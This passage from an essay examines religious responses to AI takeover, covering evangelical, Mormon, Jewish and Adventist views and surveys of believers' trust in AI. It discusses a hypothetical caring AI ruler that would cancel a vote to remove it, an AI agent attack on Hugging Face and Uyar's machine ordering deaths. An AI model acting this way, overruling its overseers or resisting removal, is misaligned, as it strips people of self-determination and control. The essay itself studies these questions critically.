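Such a guardian would resemble the caring AI ruler. People under it might be free to move house, change jobs or open a bakery and still lack self-determination. If the residents of the imagined town wanted to vote the AI out and it predicted that the next government would leave them less free, its goal would give it a reason to cancel the vote.

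### Refusing machines that nobody controls

In May 2025 a group of American evangelicals wrote to President Trump asking for "wise leadership" on AI. Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders led the group with Samuel Rodriguez, who heads a national organisation of Hispanic evangelicals. *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025), an essay on a Seventh-day Adventist website, quotes their letter. They wanted AI that helps cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

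The evangelicals' objection applies to a caring AI ruler as well as an indifferent one, because nobody can control either. If engineers learned to control a machine that intelligent, the objection would no longer apply, but the machine would also stop being a ruler.

That October, a broader coalition signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Benanti, who sets almost the same conditions in his own writing, and Glenn Beck, a Latter-day Saint broadcaster. Many unbelievers also signed, and they could do so comfortably because the text does not mention God.

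Believers have also defended the power of elected governments over AI. In 2025 Trump's budget bill contained a clause that would have stopped American states from making their own AI laws for ten years. Mormon Women for Ethical Government opposed it in an open letter, together with the National Association of Evangelicals and a coalition of Latino evangelicals. Jones reports that the Catholic populist Steve Bannon also pressured the Senate, which removed the clause.

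Jones expects the companies' pursuit of AI that replaces people to end in "the disempowerment of humanity", even without a sudden takeover, because people will gradually give up control. He worries especially about religious freedom, and first published his essay in *Liberty*, the Adventist magazine on the subject. Adventists keep the Sabbath on Saturday and have often suffered under Sunday laws. Jones asks how communities with different beliefs could live together among AI systems with superhuman powers of manipulation, whether "an atheistic elite" controls those systems or nobody does.

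The caring AI ruler would protect the town's Adventists, but another of Jones's worries would still apply. He points out that a church can adapt an AI model to its own teaching, but somebody else has already done most of the training "without your religious compass", so the model may shift the group's priorities by accident. If the town's children learned scripture from a patient and well-informed AI, their grandchildren might end up with a milder religion than the town started with, even though nobody had persecuted them. It would be hard to say whether anybody had wronged them.

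According to Jones, Gerrit W. Gong, a leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, told an interfaith meeting in Istanbul in July 2025 that power in a few hands threatens the common good, especially when some of those few "think they know best for all society". A Nigerian coalition of Muslim and Christian leaders is organising around similar ideas. Gong was talking about the people who develop AI, who may be wrong to think they know best. The caring AI ruler usually does know best, so Gong's objection applies to it only if he thinks, like Estlund, that knowing best does not entitle anyone to rule.

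By September 2026 Christians had more reason to take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. In July a swarm of AI agents had launched an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, an AI development platform. An Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. In Britain, seventy MPs and peers were calling for an international agreement to ban superintelligence. In its article *AI takeover*, the newspaper Evangelicals Now asked several British Christians, most of them scientists, for their views.

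Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that had started urging caution just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. His suspicion is fair, but a warning can be true even if the motive for giving it is selfish. The evangelical writer Russell Moore makes this point in the title of *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026), in which he asks why no one cares that the heads of the most influential AI companies think their systems are almost beyond human control.

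John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought the talk of extinction "seems overblown", though he expected AI agents to be capable of catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. The biophysicist David Watts went further and called belief in the inevitability of superintelligence "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". He said that robots need electricity and humans do not. Humans did live without it for most of their history, but a modern city needs it to pump water and refrigerate insulin, so whoever controlled the power stations would control the city. Watts also thought that rival superintelligences would probably form factions and threaten one another with destruction, whereas Rost had hoped that several AIs with different goals might keep one another in check. Neither view has much evidence behind it, since nobody has observed superintelligences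 interacting.

Jewish and Christian clergy often approach AI from the belief that God made humans in his image. In Sinai and Synapses' *The Image of God in the Age of AI*, the Jewish scholar David Zvi Kalman jokes that anyone who asks a rabbi, priest or minister about AI will probably hear the phrase "image of God" within five minutes. The belief concerns human worth and doesn't settle how much people may delegate to AI.

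Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank of Yeshiva University is more definite about delegation. In March 2026 the Orthodox Union released an app that uses AI to help people study Torah, and Wiederblank argued that AI should not resolve rabbinic debates. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the Orthodox Union's warning not to rely on the app for practical rulings, but wondered what it was for in that case. The rabbis in the story of the oven would probably have agreed with him, since they refused to let even God's voice from heaven settle their argument.

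Hollander's *Rabbi Lamm, Aliens, and Imitating God in the Age of AI* revisits a 1965 essay in which Rabbi Norman Lamm considered what intelligent aliens would mean for Judaism. Lamm asked what place humans would have if they were not the only intelligent creatures, and what use God would be in a universe where humans could reproduce the processes that create life. The first question is much older than computers. Maimonides denied that the universe exists for the sake of humanity and ranked angels above people. A Jew who agrees with him can accept that a machine is more intelligent than any human and still see no reason to let it govern.

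Jones wrote in November 2025 that religious scholars had only just begun to respond to AI. Groups such as Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI had formed by then, but he still saw a need to connect abstract theology with the systems companies were building.

### Objecting to worship

James McGrath, a scholar of religion who blogs on Patheos, is less worried that AI will rebel than that people will treat "the work of their hands as divine" (*Religion And Rogue AI*, 2026). A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he pointed to "the Humans Holding the Keys" rather than to AI agents, which he insisted are not Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films.

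The two dangers are more closely connected than McGrath suggests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without authorisation, and their attack did not depend on anyone worshipping them. But people who did worship an AI might give it control, so it would not need to rebel.

Peter Levenstrong was in his church in 2026 when a former interim chief executive of OpenAI declared that humanity was giving birth to a new species. Levenstrong replies in *Made In Our Own Image* (2026) that people are making AI in their image. He means this as "a demotion", since AI is not human, just as people are not God. He recalls the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, who argued in 1841 that God is only a projection of human qualities, magnified to infinity and then worshipped. Feuerbach meant this as the end of religion. Levenstrong thinks Feuerbach would not have guessed that engineers would one day collect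 everything the species had produced, scale it up and "prepare to bow".

If every image ranks below its original, nobody should worship an AI, but something of lower rank can still have more power. Musk says that people are gods to his robots. He may be right, but Cronus was also a god to Zeus, who overthrew him. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel warns that AI has revived an ancient urge "to play God" (Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*), and people who act on that urge could lose power to what they create.

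Churches themselves can encourage the confusion. Jones describes one in Lucerne that installed a chatbot to answer questions as if it were Jesus, and then had to dispel rumours that the chatbot was hearing confessions. Avi Schiffmann, who sells an AI companion, says in the Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* that talking to such an AI is most like talking to God, because it is always present and never judges. This description does not match the God Job encounters in the Bible.

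People who object only to worshipping an AI do not object to the caring AI ruler, as long as the residents think of it roughly as they think of a public utility like the water supply.

### Trusting God to set a limit

Joseph Mattera, an American church leader, argues in The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (September 20, 2026) that God will not let machines end human history. He reasons that the world belongs to its creator and humans only look after it, so no company, government or AI has the moral authority to decide whether the human race should continue. He cites the story of Babel, where God stopped the builders by confusing their languages, and Matthew's Gospel, where Jesus says that God will cut short the worst days so that someone survives. He also notes that the Book of Revelation ends with Christ's victory and a renewed creation, not with machines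 ruling over ruins.

Mattera believes that people cannot overthrow God's purposes, but he accepts that they can cause enormous devastation, for example with nuclear weapons, and that Christians are not safe from disaster. His belief does not excuse neglecting safety, because God may have decided to save people through the precautions they take, as Calvin said of medicine.

Mattera's belief changes the choice between risking extinction and risking AI rule. If God has ruled out extinction, a plan that makes AI rule more likely in order to prevent extinction has no benefit. If God has also ruled out permanent rule by a machine, the plan's only harm is what people would suffer until Christ returns, which could be in a year or in ten thousand years. Either way, Mattera has no reason to accept an AI ruler in order to survive, however pleasant life under it might be. A Christian who is less sure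 how to apply these passages to AI would still have to weigh the two risks.

### Thiel and the fear of catastrophe

Peter Thiel also reads current events through biblical prophecy, but he most fears the people who want to stop AI. In September and October 2025, he gave four off-the-record lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and journalists obtained recordings. Thiel argued that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering world government as the way to prevent it. People in earlier centuries might have imagined this figure as a mad scientist, but Thiel thinks that today it would be somebody who wants to halt science. He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as examples.

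He has a point about enforcement. To stop anyone from building superintelligence, governments would have to inspect data centres worldwide, and officials could abuse that power. But international inspectors have visited nuclear sites for decades, and the countries that admit them remain separate states.

Thiel has drawn on Solovyov's story of an Antichrist who ends war and hunger. A superintelligence could perhaps do that, though somebody who campaigns against a technology hardly could. It would also make a more effective world government than any treaty organisation. When the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Thiel in June 2025, he suggested that the AI and surveillance technology Thiel invests in would be useful to an Antichrist. Thiel denied that he was helping to bring one about. Jones cites the same interview because Thiel seemed unsure whether he wanted the human race to endure.

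### A church for a machine

Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, used to tell his students that there is no God, but added, "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future." Epstein, who trained under Wine as a humanist chaplain, recalls this in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* as his favourite line about technology.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, took the idea literally and founded a church in California called Way of the Future. *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* (Wendland, 2022), a talk at a German Catholic congress, explains that engineers would build a god out of AI and worship it, but would also make clear to it that they had made it and expected something in return. Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that he hoped the machine would take charge but let people keep some rights, and would look after them as respected elders.

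Levandowski hoped for something close to the caring AI ruler, a god that would thank its believers, whereas believers usually thank God for having made them. An AI would act gratefully only if its training had given it goals that included gratitude. If engineers could ensure that, they would not need to worship it, and worship would be a poor substitute if they could not. Levandowski could answer that AI models learn from what people write, so a long record of respect might affect how a later model treats people, but they could leave the same record by being polite, without praying.

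Wendland says that the church closed after five years and that its remaining money went to charity. In late 2023 Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was reviving it and that a couple of thousand people were interested. Other groups have appeared since the church first closed. The Christian Post refers to cult-like movements that worship ChatGPT, and a collective called Theta Noir awaits a benevolent superintelligence.

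People can want a machine to govern without wanting to worship it. Wendland describes a mayoral election in a suburb of Tokyo in which one candidate, Matsuda Michihito, used posters showing a robot with a woman's face. Matsuda, who had his own agenda, promised to let the AI make the important decisions. He came third. Journalists in several countries asked voters why they would choose an AI, and the voters said it would be fairer, more rational and less open to corruption than a politician, and would not need a pension. If Matsuda had won, the voters would still have kept their self-determination, because they could have removed him at the next election.

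Some technologists welcome machines as successors. Larry Page, a founder of Google, holds that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. When Elon Musk worried about AI escaping control, Page called him a speciesist, and Musk says this quarrel led him to help found OpenAI. Page is not defending AI rule over humans, because humans might no longer exist in the future he welcomes.

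Some Buddhists and scientists have suggested how to build a kinder machine. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues propose that engineers adopt the bodhisattva's vow as a design principle. A bodhisattva seeks awakening for the sake of all living beings, and they think that intelligence grows as a being cares about more. Even if they are right, a bodhisattva vows to free others from suffering, not to govern them.

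### The New God Argument

The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which is independent of the Latter-day Saint church, hopes that people will use technology to become much more than human. Two of its members, Lincoln Cannon and Joseph West, developed an argument that anyone who shares this hope should also believe in a kind of God. They call beings with such powers "superhumanity". In simplified form, the argument runs:

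1. Humanity will not die out before it becomes superhuman.
2. Superhumans would probably have more destructive power than people have now, and that power would be in many hands.
3. Beings with so much destructive power in so many hands would probably destroy themselves unless they were more compassionate than people are now.
4. So superhumans would probably be more compassionate than people are now.
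5. Superhumans would probably create many worlds like those in their own past.
6. If they would, they probably created this world too.
7. So beings more compassionate than people probably created this world.

Cannon and West take the first premise on trust. The sixth premise resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation. If one original world leads to a thousand created copies, and nobody can tell which kind of world they are in, the chance that a given world is the original is about 1 in 1,000.

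The third premise could reassure people who expect a superintelligence, because it connects great power with kindness, but it depends on many beings holding that power. If a million people could each destroy a city, everybody would have to be remarkably kind, or at least closely watched, for society to survive. A single AI that held all the power would have no rivals to restrain it and could survive without compassion. Beings can also be peaceful among themselves and cruel to weaker ones, as people have been in avoiding nuclear war since 1945 while keeping billions of chickens in cages.

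The conclusion also faces an old objection to belief in God, that a world created by compassionate beings would not contain plague and famine. Cannon and West could say that a world in which people grow into gods has to include hardship, much as Aquinas said that martyrs need persecutors.

Cannon and West's view gives a surprising reason to refuse a permanent AI ruler. Latter-day Saints traditionally believe that people can become like God, so God's children are supposed to grow up. This is nearly the opposite of the eternal childhood that Kahane dislikes. A caring AI that kept its subjects healthy, safe and forever in its charge would hinder that growth. An AI could avoid this by helping people become its equals, but they could then check its power, and it would no longer rule them.

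### Uyar's technocratic theocracy

In *ASI as the New God* (2024), Tevfik Uyar compares the traditional attributes of God with those a superintelligence might have. Uyar warns that people may treat an AI as a god without any church or doctrine.

| Attribute | God | A superintelligence, according to Uyar |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Unlimited | Vast ability to solve problems, but not unlimited |
| Knowledge | Knows everything, including thoughts and the future | Draws on enormous amounts of data and makes the best forecasts |
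| Presence | Everywhere | Wherever people have connected devices |
| Goodness | Good and just, though he may punish | May develop its own idea of goodness, which people may not share |
| Moral authority | The highest | None of its own |
| Creation | Made the universe | Might make virtual worlds |
| Relationship | Believers pray and feel guided | Users talk to it and ask its advice |

A superior AI resembles God least in goodness and moral authority. These matter most to step 3, the claim that such an AI could resemble God in the respects that matter. But Uyar is describing how people would *see* a superintelligence, and he thinks they could easily overlook these differences.

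Uyar points out that nobody checks a one-dollar calculator's answer when it multiplies two five-digit numbers. He expects people to extend the same trust to a superintelligence that ends a famine, cures diseases or repairs the climate, as earlier peoples trusted gods who sent the flood of the Nile or healed the sick. Each success would strengthen the belief that the machine cannot be wrong, and people would give it more power, which would bring more successes. Politicians would gladly leave hard decisions to it, and after some years hardly anyone would have much practice in making them.

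Uyar then imagines that this AI, which has already ended a world war, names a hundred people who must die tomorrow for the good of future generations, without explaining why. If the public and its leaders decide that the machine must know something they do not, they live in what Uyar calls a "technocratic theocracy". He calls it a theocracy because people obey a power whose reasons they cannot examine, and technocratic because scientific experts stand between the people and the machine, as priests once stood between people and God. The experts and anyone else who could influence the machine would gain great power, and he expects them to suppress dissent.

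The AI's decision differs from a calculator's answer because nobody can check whether a hundred deaths will help people who have not been born, while anyone can check a multiplication with a pencil. If the AI had made ten thousand decisions that residents could check, and all of them had turned out well, residents would be sensible to trust it about the next bridge or vaccine. But if none of those decisions had involved killing anybody, its record would be much weaker evidence about the list.

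Uyar is less persuasive about believers. He says they see no conflict between God's goodness and the punishment of whole nations, because they assume the punishment serves a greater good. Many believers reason this way, but Abraham objected to this kind of punishment when God told him about Sodom. Kant thought Abraham should also have doubted the voice that told him to kill his son. Someone who learned religion from these examples might be among the first to ask about the hundred names.

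Uyar proposes that schools teach critical thinking, that developers make their systems transparent, and that governments prevent any company from monopolising the technology. He admits that these measures may not be strong enough. He also suggests a worldwide law against using AI in political decisions unless people can fully understand how it works. Rost doubts that citizens could follow a superintelligence's reasons even if they could see them. If he is right, Uyar's law would keep every superintelligence out of government.

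## What studies show about believers and AI

Uyar expects people to trust a successful machine much as earlier peoples trusted their gods. If he is right, people who already trust a god might be the first to trust such a machine. This matters for step 1 of the argument, which moves from believers' opinions to ordinary moral views. Anyone who takes that step by averaging everybody's opinions needs to know what believers think about machines. If most people who welcome God's rule would hate being ruled by an AI, counting their opinions makes the average view of disempowerment more negative.

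Psychologists have studied who takes advice from AI, who trusts it and who fears it, and their findings conflict. No psychologist seems to have asked believers whether they would accept an AI ruler.

### Thinking about God and taking a machine's advice

People often prefer a person's recommendation to a program's, even when the program does better. Psychologists call this tendency algorithm aversion. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) predicted that this aversion would weaken when people had God in mind, and they tested the prediction in eight experiments with 2,462 people.

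In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them. Other experiments used subtler reminders of God. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes one in which patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either secular music or music that evoked God. Another compared people at different distances from a place of worship. The recommendations concerned food, films, mutual funds, dental treatments and romantic partners.

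People who were thinking about God relied less on human recommenders and were more willing to consider an AI's suggestion, but they did not come to prefer the AI. People otherwise lean clearly towards the human, and Cutright says that thinking about God brought the split "closer to 50/50 in many situations".

Karataş and Cutright think this happens because God makes people feel small, which leads them to notice that humans make mistakes and so to see less reason to insist on a human adviser. Two of the experiments supported this explanation. Another tested the alternative explanation that people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, and found no evidence for it.

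That last result is a small problem for the argument from belief in God, because step 3 relies on a resemblance between God and a superior AI. If Karataş and Cutright are right, their participants had simply come to think less of human judgement, and a machine was the alternative they were offered. Someone else who felt just as small could conclude that the fallible humans who built the machine had probably made mistakes in building it.

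Karataş and Cutright also found support in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisors, programs that give financial advice. These data cannot show that thinking about God leads anyone to use a robo-advisor, because the people who use them may also differ in income, age or distrust of bankers.

Cutright, who teaches marketing, suggests that companies start selling AI recommendations in religious areas and use "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind". If that worked, a company could get customers to trust its AI by making them feel insignificant.

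### The failed replication

Thinking about God may not make people more accepting of AI in decision-making. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online, closely following the original procedures. None produced an effect that differed reliably from zero. FORRT's online atlas of replications gives effect sizes of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of them in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*.

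These figures are correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If half of all participants take the AI's recommendation, a correlation of 0.03 means that about 51.5% of those who thought about God take it, compared with 48.5% of the others.

Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so they have no new evidence about dental patients or music. They could not explain why the published effects had disappeared, and concluded only that the evidence is less compelling than it appeared in the original paper.

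Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, proposed two reasons why the effect might appear in some studies but not others: how seriously participants took the writing task, and what they already thought of AI. Both are plausible. Someone who types a few careless words about God to collect a fee has barely thought about God. But researchers cannot safely fix this by counting only the careful writers, because people who write carefully about God may be more devout than people who write carefully about something else. The two groups would then differ in more than the task. Public attitudes to AI have also changed a great deal since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and will change again. An effect that depends on those attitudes would be a poor guide to how believers will respond to a superintelligence.

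In *How thinking about God transforms self recognition and AI preferences* (2025), a Japanese team, Hitsuwari, Hayashi and colleagues, asked participants to write about either God or their daily activities. One study had 168 participants and another had 120 Christians and Shintoists. In both, writing about God made people feel smaller, but it did not make them think worse of human beings or change how they rated AI-generated art or what investments they chose. Hitsuwari and colleagues suggest that many Japanese people see the divine as close to them and more like an equal. The samples were small enough that the studies could have missed a modest effect, but together with the American replication they make a large one unlikely.

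Even a solid result would not have shown how lifelong belief affects people, because writing about God for a few minutes is very different. A devout person may have God in mind all day, in which case a reminder would add nothing.

### Whom believers ask

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) examined lasting differences between people. The researchers surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and 347 more in September, asking how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from "never" to "once a day or more". People who prayed and went to services more often also sought this advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, roughly ten times the largest effects in the replication, and they held after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and politics.

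In the second survey, Zheng and colleagues tested whether believers do this because they are used to obeying. Religious participants did care more about deference to authority, and on its own that seemed to account for about a third of the link. But deference added nothing when the researchers considered several explanations together. Religious people were also somewhat more inclined to see chatbots as humanlike, but this added nothing either. A belief that moral questions have objectively right answers did not explain the link even on its own.

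A habit of asking for advice explained about 70% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second. Religious people also more often consulted the 13 other sources of moral advice the survey listed, none of them religious. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions explained a smaller part of the link. In the second survey, though, religious people were no longer reliably more likely to hold that belief once the researchers controlled for age, politics and the other factors.

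The finding about deference is less conclusive than it looks. Deferential people may be quicker to see a chatbot as an authority and may consult it for that reason. In a statistical model that includes both deference and perceived authority, this effect would be counted entirely under perceived authority. The data also come from single surveys, so they cannot show that religion causes anyone to consult a machine. More than half the participants were Christians, and each survey included only four Muslims.

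Still, the habit of consulting several advisers gives little support to the argument from belief in God, since people who wanted one infallible adviser would presumably consult fewer. A woman who asks her priest, her sister and a chatbot whether to forgive her brother may get three different answers. She trusts the chatbot a little, but she does not obey it or let it decide for her.

### Trust and fear

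Other surveys find religious people more hostile to AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious ones tended to see AI as a threat. The American survey also measured dislike of "playing God" and belief that God made humans in his image, and the results suggest that moral attitudes to interfering with nature may be part of the reason.

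*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports what the American public and AI researchers think about machines that might have experiences of their own. Religious members of the public were more likely than others to support regulating these machines now and banning them. Religious researchers, however, were more likely than other researchers to say that governments should encourage the development of such machines. Working on AI may change what people think their faith implies about it, or religious people who dislike AI may avoid working on it.

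Findings about students are mixed too. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, cites a survey of Polish university students by Kozak and Fel, who found that strongly religious students seemed more prone to fear AI. But *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, reports that more religious students expressed more trust in it. These findings need not contradict each other, because a student can trust a program to correct her essay and still fear what such programs will do to her profession.

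American Christians seem to combine the two attitudes in the same way. In a November 2025 survey by the Barna Group, a Christian research organisation, 48% of practising Christians said they trusted AI to help them grow spiritually, according to Christianity Daily's *Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI for Spiritual Growth*. Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI* reports that they also use AI more often than most Americans do. But in a Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers two months earlier, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The figure was 67% among evangelicals and 55% among the others, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity*. The churchgoers split almost evenly, 44% to 43%, on whether a pastor may use AI to help prepare a sermon.

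Using AI to prepare a sermon is very different from letting it govern. If churchgoers disagree about whether a pastor may use AI to find a sermon illustration, we cannot assume they would let it overrule their town council.

### God, machines and governments as substitutes

Belief in God could also make people *less* inclined to rely on a machine, if God already gives them what the machine offers. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) note that people turn to religion partly for practical help. People pray when ill or short of money, and shamans in many societies predict the weather. If robots and AI meet these needs, people may have less use for God. The researchers looked for this pattern in four very different settings.

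| Setting | People | Measure of automation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–2019 | About 2 million | Number of industrial robots | Religiosity fell about 3% a decade where robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare |
| 110 American metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Over 1 million | Growth in industrial robots | Religiosity fell about 3% a decade where growth was high, with no reliable change where it was low |
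| New Zealand, 2009–2020 | 69,021 | Importance of programming in a person's job | The odds of believing in God were 45% lower for people well above the average |
| A food factory in Indonesia, three weeks | 238 | How often employees used AI at work | Employees who used AI more were less religious a week later, even allowing for how religious they were before |

The international results are adjusted for national wealth, mobile phones and access to electricity, so they do not merely show that richer countries are less religious. But industrial robots are a crude stand-in for AI, since they do not offer the kind of help people pray for. The New Zealand measure is also indirect, because many programmers in 2009 did not work with AI. People did tend to lose their belief after moving into such jobs, though this change was much smaller than the differences between individuals.

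Jackson and colleagues then ran an experiment in which about 1,400 people read three short passages, either about advances in AI or about other science. The AI group read about ChatGPT, for example, while the science group read about photosynthesis and a brain region involved in sign language. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the reading strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. The AI group's ratings were 0.71 points lower on average, and 1.05 points lower among religious participants.

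This does not mean that reading about ChatGPT weakened anybody's faith. A believer who reads about photosynthesis may admire God for creating it, and she has less reason to admire him for a chatbot, so she would give the chatbot a low rating even if her faith were unchanged. Jackson and colleagues attribute the gap to participants connecting AI less closely with the laws of nature, which they take as a sign that AI seems to escape those laws. But participants would probably also connect a zip fastener less closely with the laws of nature than they would photosynthesis, because it is an invention. Jackson and colleagues concede that their question about laws of nature was an imperfect measure.

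In further surveys, religious people in the United States and around the world viewed automation less favourably than other people did, even after accounting for their views of science. Cutright had said that religious people generally have a stronger preference for AI recommendations than other people do. Both could be true if believers dislike automation in general but do not mind a program recommending a film.

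An older theory extends the idea of substitution to governments. In *God and the Government*, Kay and colleagues (2008) proposed that people find a random world hard to bear, so when they feel they have little control over their lives, they compensate by believing more firmly that God or the state is in control. In one experiment, people recalled a recent event that they either had or had not controlled. Those who recalled a lack of control then expressed more belief in a God who controls events.

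If God and the state can substitute for each other as sources of order, a believer should need an AI government less than an atheist does. The people most tempted by a machine ruler would be those who had lost faith in both God and politicians. The residents of the town under the caring AI ruler control less than they used to, so the theory implies that some might cling to the AI and others might start going to church.

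The experiment's result did not replicate, however. In *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They fixed their methods and analysis in advance, and Kay was one of the researchers. Remembering a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country. Among Americans, but not among the Dutch, people who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in such a God. The replication did not test the theory's claim about governments. Kay and colleagues had supported that claim with survey data from 67 countries, in which people who felt less in control of their lives tended to support more government control.

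Research on values gives the argument from belief in God somewhat better support. *Values and Religiosity* (Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle, 2004) combined 21 samples from 15 countries in which people had rated what mattered to them. Religious people tended to give more weight to tradition and conformity, and less to self-direction (thinking and acting independently). This fits Kahane's suggestion that people who believe in God may not fully value independence, in which case they might mind an AI ruler less. But people who value tradition are unlikely to welcome such a large change of government. Wanting to think for oneself is also different from wanting a vote, and many people who would never question their priest care strongly about elections.

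### From choosing a film to accepting a ruler

A person could follow a machine's advice every day and still object to being ruled by one permanently. He can walk out of a film it recommended or sell a fund it told him to buy. A dental treatment is harder to undo, but he can refuse it, and it affects only him. Under a permanent AI ruler, nobody could refuse or reverse the decisions that mattered most, including people who may never have liked the idea.

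The experiments also gave people a choice between a human adviser and an AI one. Participants who preferred the AI gave up no power, since they made the decision either way. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, a study of how much involvement people want AI to have in various tasks, notes that in most cases AI currently recommends and humans make the final decision. A preference for AI advice should not be read as consent to let AI make the final decision.

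The Heartland Institute and Rasmussen Reports came closer to asking about rule when they asked 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 about giving "an advanced AI system authority to control public policymaking decisions". The Christian Post's *Survey* reports that 41% were in favour. In a Blue Rose Research poll, by contrast, 59% of American adults rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. The two polls sampled different age groups and asked different questions. Authority over policy need not be permanent, and respondents to the first poll might well have assumed that the next Congress could take it back.

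No published poll seems to break down views of rule by a superintelligence by religion. A useful survey would have to describe the ruler fully and offer people a real trade. It could ask something like this:

*Suppose an AI governs the world and nobody can ever remove it. It reliably acts for people's good. It leaves most decisions to them and overrules them only to prevent serious harm. Would you rather humanity lived under this AI for certain, or took a gamble with a 70% chance that people safely govern themselves and a 30% chance that everyone dies?*

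Health economists use gambles of this kind to measure how bad an illness is. Researchers could change the odds to estimate *v*, the value of life under the AI on a scale where extinction is 0 and self-government is 1. Someone who prefers the AI when the gamble offers a 70% chance of self-government, but takes the gamble at 80%, puts *v* between 0.7 and 0.8.

Different participants should see different versions. In a second version, people could vote the AI out every seven years. If removing that vote lowered *v* less for believers than for atheists, believers would seem to mind permanent subjection less. A third version could replace the AI with a good angel, as wise as the AI and just as impossible to remove. Believers who accepted the angel but refused the AI would be objecting to the AI or its makers rather than to the loss of self-determination.

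The researchers could also ask half the believers, before presenting the gamble, whether God's final power over them makes their lives worse. Most would probably say no. If this half then rated the AI higher than the other believers did, the argument from belief in God would have persuaded some of them. If they didn't, they might still be consistent, since they may think that God, unlike the AI, has a right to rule or cannot turn cruel. The researchers would have to ask them for their reasons.

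The gamble also gives misleading results when people don't believe its premises. A Christian who agrees with Mattera that God will never let humanity die out has no reason to fear the 30% chance of extinction, so he would take the gamble at any odds. His answers would suggest that he thought life under the AI was worthless, when he simply didn't believe in the danger. Other people would not believe that the AI would stay kind, even if the question stated that it would. The survey would need to ask about both beliefs and take them into account.

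Such a study would also need to be large. If believers and unbelievers differ by 0.05 in the value they give to life under the AI, and individual answers typically lie about 0.3 from the average, researchers would need nearly 600 people from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With three versions of the question, they would need about 3,400 people, nearly a thousand more than took part in all eight of Karataş and Cutright's experiments.
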